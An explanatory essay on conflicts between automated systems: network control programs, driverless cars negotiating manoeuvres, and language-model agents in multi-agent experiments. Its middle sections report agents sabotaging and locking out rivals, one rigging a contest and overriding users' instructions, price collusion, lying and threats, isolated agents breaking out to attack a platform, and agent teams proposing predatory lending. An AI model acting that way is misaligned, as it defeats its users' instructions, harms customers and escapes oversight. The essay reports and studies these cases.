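Brach del Prever and colleagues measured a direct conflict between two programs on Colosseum, a large emulator that reproduces radio conditions. One program gave a group of heavy data users a large share of the base station's capacity to raise their speed, while the other gave them about a tenth to save energy. Running alone, the first program delivered about 4 megabits a second. When both ran, the allocation swung back and forth and the speed fell by about half, yet the station still used more capacity than it did under the energy-saving program alone.

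Both programs were simple stand-ins that drew each new allocation at random around a fixed average, so a clash was certain. The experiment therefore shows how much speed can be lost in a conflict, but not how often commercial programs would conflict. The size of the loss also depends on the comparison, since the largest loss of speed elsewhere in the paper is about 32%.

In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) deliberately created conflicts on real radio equipment with five phones. One program divided the capacity among three groups of users, giving each roughly a third. Another guaranteed 40% of the total to one phone in each group. Those three guarantees add up to 120%, so no negotiation could satisfy them all. In 17 minutes, the researchers' detector logged 147 guarantees that exceeded a group's share and 49 occasions on which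 the three guarantees together exceeded the total. The researchers did not measure any harm to users.

### Priority, weighting and bargaining

An operator could avoid such conflicts by buying one program that does everything. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024), in *QACM*, object that the operator would then depend on a single supplier again, which Open RAN is meant to prevent. An operator that keeps separate programs needs a way to choose between their requests.

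The simplest is *fixed priority*, under which one program always wins. A *weighted sum* gives each program a score for every possible setting, multiplies the score by the program's importance and picks the setting with the highest total. A *bargaining solution*, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the programs' scores together instead of adding them. Suppose a base station has three power levels, with these invented scores:

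| Power | Speed | Energy saving | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Medium | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| High | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

If speed has priority, the station uses high power. If the station adds the scores with equal weights, it uses low power, even though that leaves users with almost no speed. If it multiplies the scores, it uses medium power, because one very low score makes the whole product low.

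The sum also depends on the units. If engineers doubled every speed score, high power would have the highest sum, but medium power would still have the highest product. The product depends instead on which outcome scores zero. In Nash's theory, that is the outcome each side would get without an agreement, so the scores measure what each side gains by agreeing.

Wadud and colleagues compared their own method, QACM, with a weighted sum and a bargaining product. QACM gives each program a minimum target and looks for a setting that meets as many targets as possible and comes close to the rest. They simulated two base stations and ten phones, where a coverage program set the power to 10 watts and an energy-saving program then cut it to 0.004 watts.

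| Importance of coverage | Method | Power chosen | Data speed | Energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Bargaining | 0.004 W | 39% below target | Well within limit |
| 50% | QACM | 0.03 W | 3% below target | At limit |
| 90% | Weighted sum | 10 W | 200% above target | 256% over limit |
| 90% | QACM | 0.04 W | 3% above target | 5% over limit |

QACM clearly came closest to the targets, but it was the only one of the three methods designed to meet them. The percentages probably refer to rescaled scores, since the paper reports energy use under bargaining as 142% below its limit, which is impossible for actual energy. The rescaling may also have put the bargaining method at a disadvantage. It makes below-average results negative, and two negative scores multiply to a positive number, so a setting that is bad for both programs can score well.

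Counting satisfied programs has a drawback too. In another of the researchers' examples, QACM found a setting that suited two programs but pushed a third below its target. When they included the third program and gave all three equal weight, QACM kept the same setting, because two satisfied programs outnumbered one. The third program met its target only after they gave it 70% of the weight.

### Waiting to see whether a conflict matters

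All of these methods act as soon as a conflict appears, although some conflicts do no harm or pass by themselves. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, tested a rule that can also leave a conflict alone or wait. Every half second, it predicts the weakest phone signal and allows for a margin of error based on its earlier mistakes. It then does one of three things:

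1. If the signal would be strong enough even in the pessimistic case, it allows both programs' requests.
2. If the signal would be too weak even in the optimistic case, it limits the energy-saving program's power cut.
3. If the outcome is uncertain, it holds back the power cut and looks again half a second later. After two such delays it has to act.

The researchers simulated 13 base stations and 117 phones, and compared this rule with doing nothing and with always giving coverage priority.

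| Method | Data speed (Mbit/s) | Energy (joules) | Decisions made while the signal was too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68.4 | 4,513 | 92.8% |
| Fixed priority for coverage | 76.8 | 4,426 | 78.5% |
| Allow, limit or wait | 80.2 | 4,396 | 58.2% |

Judging each conflict separately gave the best results on all three measures. But fixed priority alone provided about 70% of the improvement in speed, and judging conflicts separately used only 0.7% less energy than fixed priority. The signal was also still too weak in more than half of the separately judged decisions.

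Wadud and colleagues report 30% fewer interventions than under fixed priority. In the run they describe in detail, the rule limited 280 of 400 power cuts, postponed 101 and allowed 19. The rule interfered in 381 of the 400 conflicts if postponements are counted, since a postponed cut also did not happen when the program requested it.

A phone network is a good setting for this kind of judgment. A wrong choice weakens a signal for half a second, and the controller can correct it in the next round. The operator also owns the network, so it can decide how much each aim matters. But two cars about to collide get only one attempt, and they may belong to different companies.

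### Less than half a second

Suppose two driverless cars are approaching each other head-on, 45 m apart. Each is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and can brake at 7 m/s². Each needs 15²/(2 × 7), or about 16 m, to stop, so together they need 32 m. That leaves 13 m, which they cover in 0.43 seconds at their combined speed of 30 m/s. If exchanging messages once and replanning takes 0.4 seconds, they have time for only one exchange before they must brake. If they waited for a second, each would still be travelling at about 32 km/h when they collided.

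These two cars don't need to negotiate, because they can both brake at once and stop 13 m apart. An agreement becomes valuable only when braking isn't enough. For example, if they come round a bend and detect each other at 25 m, they will collide at about 25 km/h each even if both brake.

Swerving might still work. Suppose the cars must move a total of 2 m sideways to miss each other, and each can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s². Moving a distance *y* at sideways acceleration *a* takes √(2*y*/*a*) seconds. If one car moves the full 2 m, the swerve takes 0.89 seconds and requires 27 m. If each car moves 1 m in opposite directions, it takes 0.63 seconds and requires 19 m.

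Together they can avoid a crash that neither could avoid alone, but with only 6 m, or 0.2 seconds, to spare. One exchange of messages takes twice that long. They could brake while they exchange messages, but hard braking leaves less of the tyres' limited grip for steering. The calculation also ignores the time a car takes to turn its wheels, so the real margin would be smaller.

Cars travelling in the same direction have more time. At 30 m/s, a car needs 64 m to stop, so it can't stop for an obstacle it detects 60 m ahead. But it has two seconds before it reaches the obstacle and needs only 0.89 seconds to move 2 m sideways. That leaves 1.1 seconds, enough for two exchanges with a car in the next lane.

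*Decentralised Cooperative Collision Avoidance with Reference-Free Model Predictive Control* (2019) addresses this kind of emergency, in which one car swerves early so that another has room to get around an obstacle. It was part of the Multi-Car Collision Avoidance project, which was due to end with demonstrations on a test track. Such demonstrations can show that a joint swerve is physically possible, but it would be much harder to show that cars from rival companies would cooperate in one.

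In more ambitious schemes, cars would decide without human intervention which manoeuvre to make, which other cars to involve and whether to take part, according to *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023). The engineering association SAE published a protocol for sharing and coordinating manoeuvres in March 2023, and the European standards body ETSI has drafted one, according to the references in *When Cooperation Should End* (2026). That paper deals with cancelling an agreed manoeuvre. A car might have to cancel if a pedestrian stepped into the space it had agreed to use, but with 0.2 seconds left, the other car could do little in response.

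### Brake or swerve

Even with enough time, the cars might not agree, because swerving may be dangerous for the car that does it. Suppose swerving takes a car off the edge of the road. The numbers below are invented harm scores, so lower is better.

| | Car B brakes in lane | Car B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A brakes in lane** | A 4, B 4 | A 1, B 5 |
| **Car A swerves** | A 5, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

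If car B brakes, the harm to car A is 4 if it brakes and 5 if it swerves. If car B swerves, the harm to car A is 1 if it brakes and 2 if it swerves. Car A therefore does better by braking whatever B does, and the same is true of B. If both cars protect only themselves, both brake and the total harm is 8, compared with 4 if both had swerved.

Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. It is harder to solve than when two cars meet at a narrow gap, where each car does best by fitting in with the other, so an announcement is enough. Here, if car A announces that it will swerve, car B still does better to brake, and then suffers only 1. A message helps only if something else commits both cars to what they announced.

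The three methods from the phone network give different answers. With fixed priority for car A, A brakes and B swerves, which leaves B with a harm of 5. Under a weighted sum, both cars swerve if their weights are equal, but B swerves alone if A has more than three-quarters of the weight. Bargaining starts from the harm of 4 that each car would suffer without an agreement and rejects any plan that leaves either car worse off, so both cars swerve.

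The cars could also reach this result without negotiating. In the table, swerving always adds 1 to a car's own harm and takes 3 off the other's. A car that gives the other's harm a weight of *w* will therefore swerve if 3*w* is greater than 1. Any weight above one-third is enough, so the car doesn't have to count harm to strangers as much as harm to its own passengers.

If only one maker programs its cars this way, though, its customers suffer 5 whenever they meet a car that protects only itself, and that car's passengers suffer 1. That maker would struggle to sell its cars. A company that runs both cars wouldn't have this problem, because it would want the lower total.

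### How a car might share risk

Real cars must also account for cyclists and pedestrians, and they can rarely predict a crash. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) therefore describes a program that distributes small risks at every moment instead of choosing whom to hit in an emergency. The program generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each path creates for each person, defined as the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely harm.

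The estimate of harm depends on speed, weight, the angle and place of impact, and whether a vehicle protects the person. It ignores age and sex. Weight matters because the lighter vehicle's speed changes more in a crash. If a one-tonne car and a two-tonne car collide head-on, the lighter one undergoes two-thirds of the total change in speed.

The program first rules out any path whose risk is above a maximum, unless no other path is available. It would stay behind a group of cyclists, for example, if passing them were too dangerous. It then compares the remaining paths on travel time, comfort and risk. Its risk score combines four principles:

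- **Lowest overall risk.** The program prefers a low average risk across everyone involved.
- **Equality.** It also prefers small differences between one person's risk and another's.
- **Protection of the worst-off.** It tries to reduce the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely that harm is.
- **Responsibility.** It gives less weight to the risk of people who caused the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule, but never ignores them completely.

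These principles can conflict. Suppose one path exposes three people to risks of 1, 1 and 7 in a million, and another exposes each of them to a risk of 4 in a million. The first path has the lower average risk, 3 instead of 4, but the average difference between two people's risks is 4 on the first path and zero on the second. If the car gives equality more than a quarter of the weight it gives to average risk, it will take the second path and accept more risk overall.

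Geisslinger and colleagues analysed the principles in 2,000 simulated scenarios and report that a car that favours its own passengers can shift risk onto weaker road users. They also observe that carmakers have a reason to build such cars, because passengers would rather ride in one that protects them at all costs.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, think this method is incomplete because it estimates all risks from the car's own viewpoint. A car in a driver's blind spot, for example, can predict the driver's movements better than the driver can predict the car's. They also cite published criticism that some of Geisslinger and colleagues' principles are taken out of context and can directly conflict with each other.

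A simulation of 683 traffic scenarios compared three kinds of car. A selfish car considered only its own risk, an altruistic car considered only the risk to others, and a balanced car gave equal weight to both. Compared with the selfish car, the balanced car took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk itself and reduced the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic car did worst overall because it put itself in so much danger.

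The balanced car accelerated and merged into a narrow gap when others could predict its movements well. Otherwise, it slowed down and took a larger gap further back.

These results suggest that a little consideration can make a big difference, but they are risk estimates from the car's own planning program, not crash counts. The other road users in the simulation also followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the study doesn't show what would happen if two balanced cars met, or if a balanced car met a selfish one, as in the brake-or-swerve example.

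### Who may set the weights

In a phone network, the operator sets the weights and bears much of the loss if it chooses badly, but on a road the choice affects people who never bought the car. A maker that sets its own weights has a commercial reason to favour its passengers, and an owner would have a personal one. If everyone in the brake-or-swerve example favours their own passengers, everyone ends up with a harm of 4 instead of 2.

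This is a strong argument for a common rule. Mobileye similarly argues that regulators should set the braking limits that cars assume, but weights are harder for a regulator to set because, while engineers can measure how hard a car brakes, no measurement determines how much extra average risk is worth accepting for the sake of equality. Geisslinger and colleagues allow for weights that differ between cultures or even individuals, but say that more research is needed on how much difference is acceptable. Two cars with different weights could also choose incompatible paths when they met, even if each country or owner had good reasons for its choice.

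A separate issue is whether a car may accept any risk to its own passenger for a stranger's benefit. The argument against it is that the passenger relies on the car, may have paid for the ride, and may not know how the company programmed it. A passenger might reasonably expect the company to put them first, as they would expect a doctor to.

But every moving car shares out risk in some way. A driver who moves toward oncoming traffic to give a cyclist more room accepts a little more danger, and most people would call that considerate driving. On other days the passenger will be a pedestrian or a cyclist and will benefit from the same rule. In the brake-or-swerve example, the passengers themselves are better off if both cars follow the rule.

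This argument is strongest for small risks that everyone shares. It is much weaker if a car drives its passenger off a bridge to save two strangers, since the dead passenger can't benefit later. A limit on the extra risk to any one person would separate the two cases, and companies could publish the limit so that passengers knew it before they got in.

### Rules fixed beforehand or judgment at the time

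*Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) notes that researchers commonly group remedies for network conflicts by whether they intervene before a program goes live or while it is running. Acting early can limit which programs run together. PACIFISTA tests programs in advance and keeps them apart if the conflict between them exceeds a limit that the operator sets. One of the test programs could run alongside only one of four others under a strict limit, but alongside three under a looser one.

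Brach del Prever and colleagues acknowledge that some of the excluded programs could work together under certain conditions. For example, a program that raises speed might use little capacity when few people are online, which is also the aim of the energy-saving program. A fixed ban would lose that benefit, but a program that assesses current conditions could keep it.

For cars, the case for fixed rules is much stronger. A rule takes no time to negotiate, inspectors can examine it before anyone's life depends on it, and other cars can predict its effects. The pilots over Lake Constance had two sensible instructions but no common rule about which to follow, and the few seconds before the collision were too little time to work one out.

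Judgment also depends on predictions, which can differ between cars even if their makers use the same formula. Two approaching cars may therefore each choose a different plan for the pair and steer into each other, as cars with clashing conventions would. A fixed rule about which way to steer would prevent this, but it could steer one of the cars into a cyclist.

A workable division would therefore leave very little to decide in the last half second. Regulators could set the weights, the limit on extra risk and the side to which cars steer. Each car would only have to check whether that side was clear, and swerve if it was. In the invented example, each car that swerves reduces the total harm by 2, whatever the other does, so the cars wouldn't have to exchange messages. A car with a cyclist beside it would stay in its lane and brake, and only the passengers in the other car would bear the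 extra risk of swerving.

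## Do more capable agents settle conflicts better?

A rule about which way to swerve covers only the conflicts that somebody foresaw. Software agents built on language models can at least discuss unforeseen ones, and each new generation is better at planning. If these agents also get better at resolving conflicts, part of the problem may shrink without special effort.

Hammond and colleagues expect agents that share a goal to miscoordinate less as they get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, except where they have no time to talk. Conflicts between agents with different goals may get worse, because greater ability also helps an agent get past the technical, legal and social barriers that usually restrain selfish behaviour. Capable systems could also find compromises that people had missed, but they might have more complicated disputes of their own. Hammond and colleagues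 compare them to adults, who can stop children from fighting but still fight among themselves.

### When agents want the same thing

The harmony game is a very easy test of the first expectation. Two players each choose green or blue, and green is better for each of them whatever the other does. In the version used in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), a player who chooses green earns 8 points if the other also chooses green and 7 otherwise. If both choose blue, they earn 3 each. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, almost always chose green. Models without this step often chose blue, and when they chose green, they were probably copying a generous partner.

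This supports the first expectation, but only for an easy case, where the players just have to recognise their own interest. Two cars at a narrow gap have a harder problem because each has to guess which of two equally good solutions the other will choose.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether agents help each other when they lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of the same model each had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Agents could request or send pieces without penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. Every agent had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting finished work immediately. The table shows some models' results as a percentage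 of that number.

| Model | Normal rules | System makes all requests | System answers all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 did much worse than o3-mini, a weaker model from the same company. Across all eight models in the study, general ability barely correlated with the result, although eight is too few to rule out a moderate link.

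The last two columns separate willingness from skill. When the system answered every request, o3 did nearly as well as the simple program, so it could ask for the right information and finish its tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 managed only 15%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 and o3-mini were withholding information. Withholding may not fully explain o3-mini's result, since it answered about 95% of requests under normal rules. The automatic requests may have changed how it behaved.

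A small bonus for sharing helped the models that withheld information, and step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the scores of those that made mistakes. All eight models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Anthropic tested newer models on a job in which agents depend on each other's work. Teams of 10 to 80 copies of one Claude model had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. They had a forum and a shared code repository. Agents proposed their finished work as changes, which then had to be merged into the common program.

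Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest of the five models, edited the same files, and their changes often conflicted. In teams of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both teams completed few of them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes merged, largely because they hardly worked together. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5, the newest model, both shared files and got most of their changes merged.

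A count of merged changes alone would not have shown this difference. Every team's game was slow and hard to play, even when the team's changes merged smoothly. Giving agents fixed roles or appointing one as chief executive made little difference.

The clearest sign of progress comes from a simpler test, in which four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were split among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so dividing the information reduced accuracy even for the best groups.

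### Three agents and one program

Anthropic also gave agents instructions that they could not all carry out. In each episode, three copies of one Claude model had to move the same program to a new programming language, but each was assigned a different language. Nobody told the copies about each other. They worked for up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

All the models tested soon began to sabotage their rivals while protecting their own work. They assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and their methods became more aggressive as the conflict continued. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups:

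- **Force.** One agent shut the others out.
- **Passivity.** All but one gave up.
- **Truce.** All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Not settled.** The conflict was still going on when the time ran out.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 episodes (98%). Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

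In the successful episodes, the agents worked out that the others had different instructions and were not simply hostile. Many apologised in notes to each other, removed the harmful code and asked a human to intervene. Asking a human was sensible because only the people who had given the instructions could decide which language they wanted.

Some truces were less neutral. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language made the program run best. In one of these, the agent working in Rust shaped the contest by looking for tests that would seem fair but probably favour Rust. Rust won, and the other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions. This was much better than sabotage, but the agents had settled a question that belonged to their users.

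### Why ability is not enough

Judging by final outcomes, better models seem to make peace more often, but Anthropic doesn't draw that conclusion. Mythos-class agents often locked out their rivals before resolving the conflict. In some episodes they won by force, then reversed what they had done and agreed to a truce. A count of final outcomes leaves out the damage done before the conflict ended, and a more capable agent can do that damage faster.

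Anthropic suspects that to settle a conflict, an agent has to consider what the other agents want and how they will react, and to stop and consult a human when its instructions are ambiguous. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the other agents. Consulting a human can conflict with an agent's usefulness, because developers want agents to get around obstacles without help, and here the obstacle was another agent's work. Anthropic concludes that coordination does not follow naturally from greater intelligence or from making each agent well behaved on its own. It sees no sign that the failures will go away on their own, though it doesn't regard them as permanent.

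The 98% also comes from self-play, where every Mythos 5 agent dealt with copies of itself. Copies may guess each other's motives and accept the same compromise more easily. With another company's agent, a Mythos 5 agent might offer a truce and be shut out. Anthropic's results don't include mixed groups, which would be a better test for separately built agents.

Older experiments show how reasoning can make cooperation worse. In a *public goods game*, players decide how much to put into a common pot, which grows and is then divided equally. Suppose four players have 20 points each and the pot doubles. If they all contribute everything, each ends up with 40. If one player keeps its 20 while the others contribute everything, it ends up with 50 and the others get 30 each. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 20.

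*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports that groups of GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, earned more in such games than groups of the reasoning model o1. The more o1 players a group had, the less it earned. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise found more free-riding among reasoning models.

These results are compatible with those from the harmony game, because in both games reasoning helps a player find the move that earns it the most. In the harmony game that move also benefits the other player, but in a public goods game it hurts the group. Hammond and colleagues make the same distinction between shared and conflicting goals.

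However, training seems to matter more than reasoning ability. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models, which played competitive games in similar ways but differed enormously in how much they cooperated. Which company made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation did.

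A change in Anthropic's training had a similarly large effect. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes how Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated vending business. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and training meant to protect Claude from exploitation by other agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. So the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 may come partly from training, and Anthropic's experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of capability.

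Better models may also need outside help to coordinate. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models from three companies on everyday tasks with simulated users, such as ordering food as a group. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A designated leader and clear priorities improved the results when the agents shared a budget. Preventing agents from ordering before they had read their messages helped with group orders. An operator can add measures like these without waiting for a better model.

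### When cooperation does the harm

Agents can also settle conflicts at someone else's expense. Anthropic set up a market in which three to eight agents sold goods, and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without one still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. The sellers avoided a price war, but customers would have paid higher prices as a result.

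METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports a much more serious case from July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an unsanctioned attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

Teams with legitimate jobs can also behave less ethically than single agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of Claude agents with single agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethics. Ten were consultancy jobs based on real enforcement cases, and two were software projects. With Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher on the business goals and lower on ethics. For the consultancy jobs, the ethics score measured how well a proposal followed the principles that Anthropic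 publishes for Claude.

In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report in their summary of the study that a single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, because it considered this predatory lending, and proposed a financial health programme instead. A team of agents proposed targeting people in poor areas with loans that would refinance automatically, and added a plan to reduce regulatory scrutiny. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

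The division of labour was part of the cause, because an agent that only searched the web or projected revenue tended not to consider whether the whole plan was acceptable. Some agents did object, but others ended the disagreement by ignoring their emails and then no longer writing to them.

Refusals explain only some of the difference. Among proposals that did what the client asked, those from single agents still scored more than two points higher than those from teams on a seven-point ethics scale. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also preferred the single agents' work on ethical grounds.

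With Opus 4.5, the teams' ethics deficit fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy jobs and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a task about deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. But when the job was to recommend news articles that would attract many readers, the deficit stayed at 0.14. Single agents and teams both recommended less misinformation than before, but the teams remained just as far behind. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.5 for safety in agent work, so the improvement in the other tasks may not be due to greater general ability. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap between teams and single agents, partly because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone.

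Anderson sees a difficult balance in training, because agents trained to work for a group may follow the group when it goes wrong, while agents trained to stick to their own task may fight other agents over it. A better score on truces is therefore not enough to show that a model is safer among other agents.

### What carries over to vehicles

Cars mostly share an interest in avoiding a crash, so greater ability should help them even if each acts only in its own interest. At the narrow gap, a car that predicts better will more often be sure enough to go, and both cars gain when it does.

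In the brake-or-swerve example, two selfish cars would both brake even if each could predict exactly what the other would do. They would swerve only if each put enough weight on harm to the other. Engineers have to choose that weight, and a car won't acquire it just by becoming more capable.

In the software experiments, Claude agents sometimes took two hours to settle a conflict, while two cars on a collision course may have half a second. The experiments are a better guide to the slower decisions behind a fleet, such as where taxis wait or which company's cars use a charging station. Rival owners could give the programs that make those decisions conflicting instructions, and the programs could wrongly treat a competitor's ordinary behaviour as obstruction.

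Rival fleets would normally have no access to each other's computers, which rules out much of the sabotage in Anthropic's experiment. Their cars could still block each other by occupying the same space. Opus 4.8 agents avoid conflict by each keeping to their own files. Dividing up the space in the same way would work for drones with separate blocks of airspace, but not for cars that have to use the same street.

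In another Anthropic test, an agent used reports from four scouts to make decisions such as which route to take. It was not warned that one scout sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A car could use the same skill to discount false radio messages, if it could spot them quickly enough.

Asking a human for help is harder to use in other settings. It worked well for three software agents because the program could wait for an answer. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars also asked for help when they were unsure, but hundreds of them needed the same staff at once.

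## Can harmful combinations be found before deployment, and who answers for the rest?

Companies could look for conflicts before release by testing every combination of AI systems that might meet, but there may be too many combinations to test, and rival companies would have to cooperate.

### 780 pairs

If ten makers each run one version of their driving software in a city, the ten versions form 45 pairs. But makers release updates gradually and keep older models on the road, so each might have four versions running at once. Those 40 versions form 780 pairs, 720 of them between different makers, and 9,880 groups of three.

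Computers could test every pair in simulation. A test of 1,000 situations per pair would cover only 20 road layouts, in five kinds of weather, with ten sets of starting positions. In *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, Huai, Chen and colleagues report that DoppelTest, their program for testing several simulated cars at once, takes about 47 seconds per situation on average. At that speed, one computer would need 14 months for all 780 pairs, and a hundred would need about four days. The groups of three would take the hundred computers nearly eight weeks. DoppelTest gives each car the others' exact positions, so tests that also simulated cameras and radar would take longer.

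Updates keep adding combinations to test. If every maker replaces one of its four versions each month, the city gets 120 new versions a year. Each forms a pair with 39 others, so testers have 4,680 new pairs to check, and the results for the replaced versions are out of date.

Access is a harder problem, because rivals don't share their software. Chiodo and Müller point out that one car's designer doesn't necessarily know what another designer has built into a different car, so neither may be able to predict how the two cars will behave together. The same is true of software agents. According to an essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, no framework requires or even enables AI laboratories to test their agents against each other's. The essay proposes secure, neutral environments where models from different companies could be tested together.

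### What copies of one program reveal

Researchers have mostly got around the access problem by filling the simulated road with copies of a single program. DoppelTest, by Huai and colleagues, does this with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. It passes each copy's position, direction and speed to the other copies as if their own sensors had detected them. It then varies the number of cars, their routes and start times, the pedestrians and the traffic lights, and keeps the variations that come closest to causing a crash or a traffic offence.

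DoppelTest runs copies of Apollo against each other because scripted traffic produces misleading crashes. For comparison, the researchers ran one Apollo car among scripted vehicles that held a constant speed and ignored everyone else. In 240 hours, this produced 1,109 situations with collisions, all caused by the scripted vehicles, usually by driving into the back of the Apollo car. In the same time, DoppelTest found 165 situations with a crash or other violation. In 42 of them, a simulated pedestrian walked into a slow car that had the right of way. The researchers traced the other 123 to faults in Apollo.

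| What the Apollo car did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Reacted too late when another road user changed direction | 41 |
| Rolled slowly through a stop sign | 33 |
| Failed to avoid something moving slowly into its path | 19 |
| Predicted another road user's path wrongly | 12 |
| Used the oncoming lane unsafely | 9 |
| Drove on at a red light | 5 |
| Went first at a junction when it should have given way | 2 |
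| Found no route although one existed | 2 |

About a third of these cases involve stop signs, red lights or missing routes, and these faults could occur on an empty road. Many of the others could also occur with a human driver nearby. DoppelTest therefore measures how many of a program's faults are revealed among other automated cars, not how often such cars would clash in ordinary traffic.

One crash did depend on three cars responding to each other. Car A had stopped, and car B pulled into the oncoming lane to pass it. Car B then noticed car C approaching and stopped on the centre line to give way. Car C took the stationary car B for a fixed obstacle and pulled out to go around it, but car A was in the way, so car C stopped too. Car B no longer had to give way, so it turned back into its own lane and hit car A, which had started moving. Talos made a similar mistake in 2007 when it treated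 a stopped car as permission to go.

*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents EVITA, a program that favours situations in which cars often change their planned paths, in many different ways, because of another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign. It doesn't search directly for crashes. On a simulated street in Sunnyvale, California, EVITA produced 53 collisions of 14 types between Apollo cars, while DoppelTest produced 30 collisions of 4 types. A type is a combination of the point of impact, the relative speed and the angle.

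Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. Their tests on highways and suburban roads support this. On the Sunnyvale street, however, DoppelTest produced slightly more varied interactions than EVITA but found fewer types of collision, so something else must explain at least part of the difference there.

Like STCLocker, which searches for deadlocks, both programs run copies of one system in each test, so they can't find a clash between two makers' conventions. Huai and colleagues can blame Apollo for any crash between the cars only because Apollo drives all of them. If two companies' cars crashed in the same simulator, the crash alone wouldn't show which company had to change its software.

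DoppelTest suggests how rivals could test together without revealing their code. The copies of the driving program in its simulation exchange only positions, directions and speeds, so each company could in principle keep its program on its own computers and send just that information to a neutral laboratory. The companies would need a common map, clock and data format. Without a common format, Cavaleri and colleagues had to write converters just to compare two research simulators. The laboratory would also have to limit how often a company could repeat a test, or the company could learn exactly how aggressively its cars can drive before a rival's car gives way.

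### Trials that start small

Some problems will appear only in real use. In their 2025 guidance for organisations that run several software agents, Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm. They also recommend combining simulation with records of actual behaviour, comparison with a baseline and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. For cars, the stages might be a closed track, then a few quiet streets, then a whole district.

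The guidance assumes that one organisation controls all the agents and can stop the trial at any time. Rival fleets would have to plan their trials together, and a small trial reveals little about how they interact. If two makers each start with a tenth of their planned cars, spread across the city, one maker's cars will meet the other's only about a hundredth as often as they would with the full fleets.

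Suppose the trial produces 1,000 such meetings and no serious clash. The true rate is then probably below 3 in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule. The full fleets would meet 100,000 times in the same period, so even 300 serious clashes would be compatible with the trial's result. The makers could learn more by sending their trial cars to the same tenth of the city, where they would meet ten times as often.

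### Registers, licences and cut-outs

Since nobody can check every combination beforehand, Chiodo and Müller propose three further measures:

- **A register** would list the riskiest systems, with a description of what each does, who controls it and where it operates.
- **A licence** would be compulsory for those who develop or deploy such systems, and a regulator could revoke it after serious harm.
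- **An automatic cut-out** would stop or slow a program whose behaviour suddenly changed. They suggest that a limit of $1 million of trades a minute could have saved Knight Capital, whose faulty program traded about $29 million a minute.

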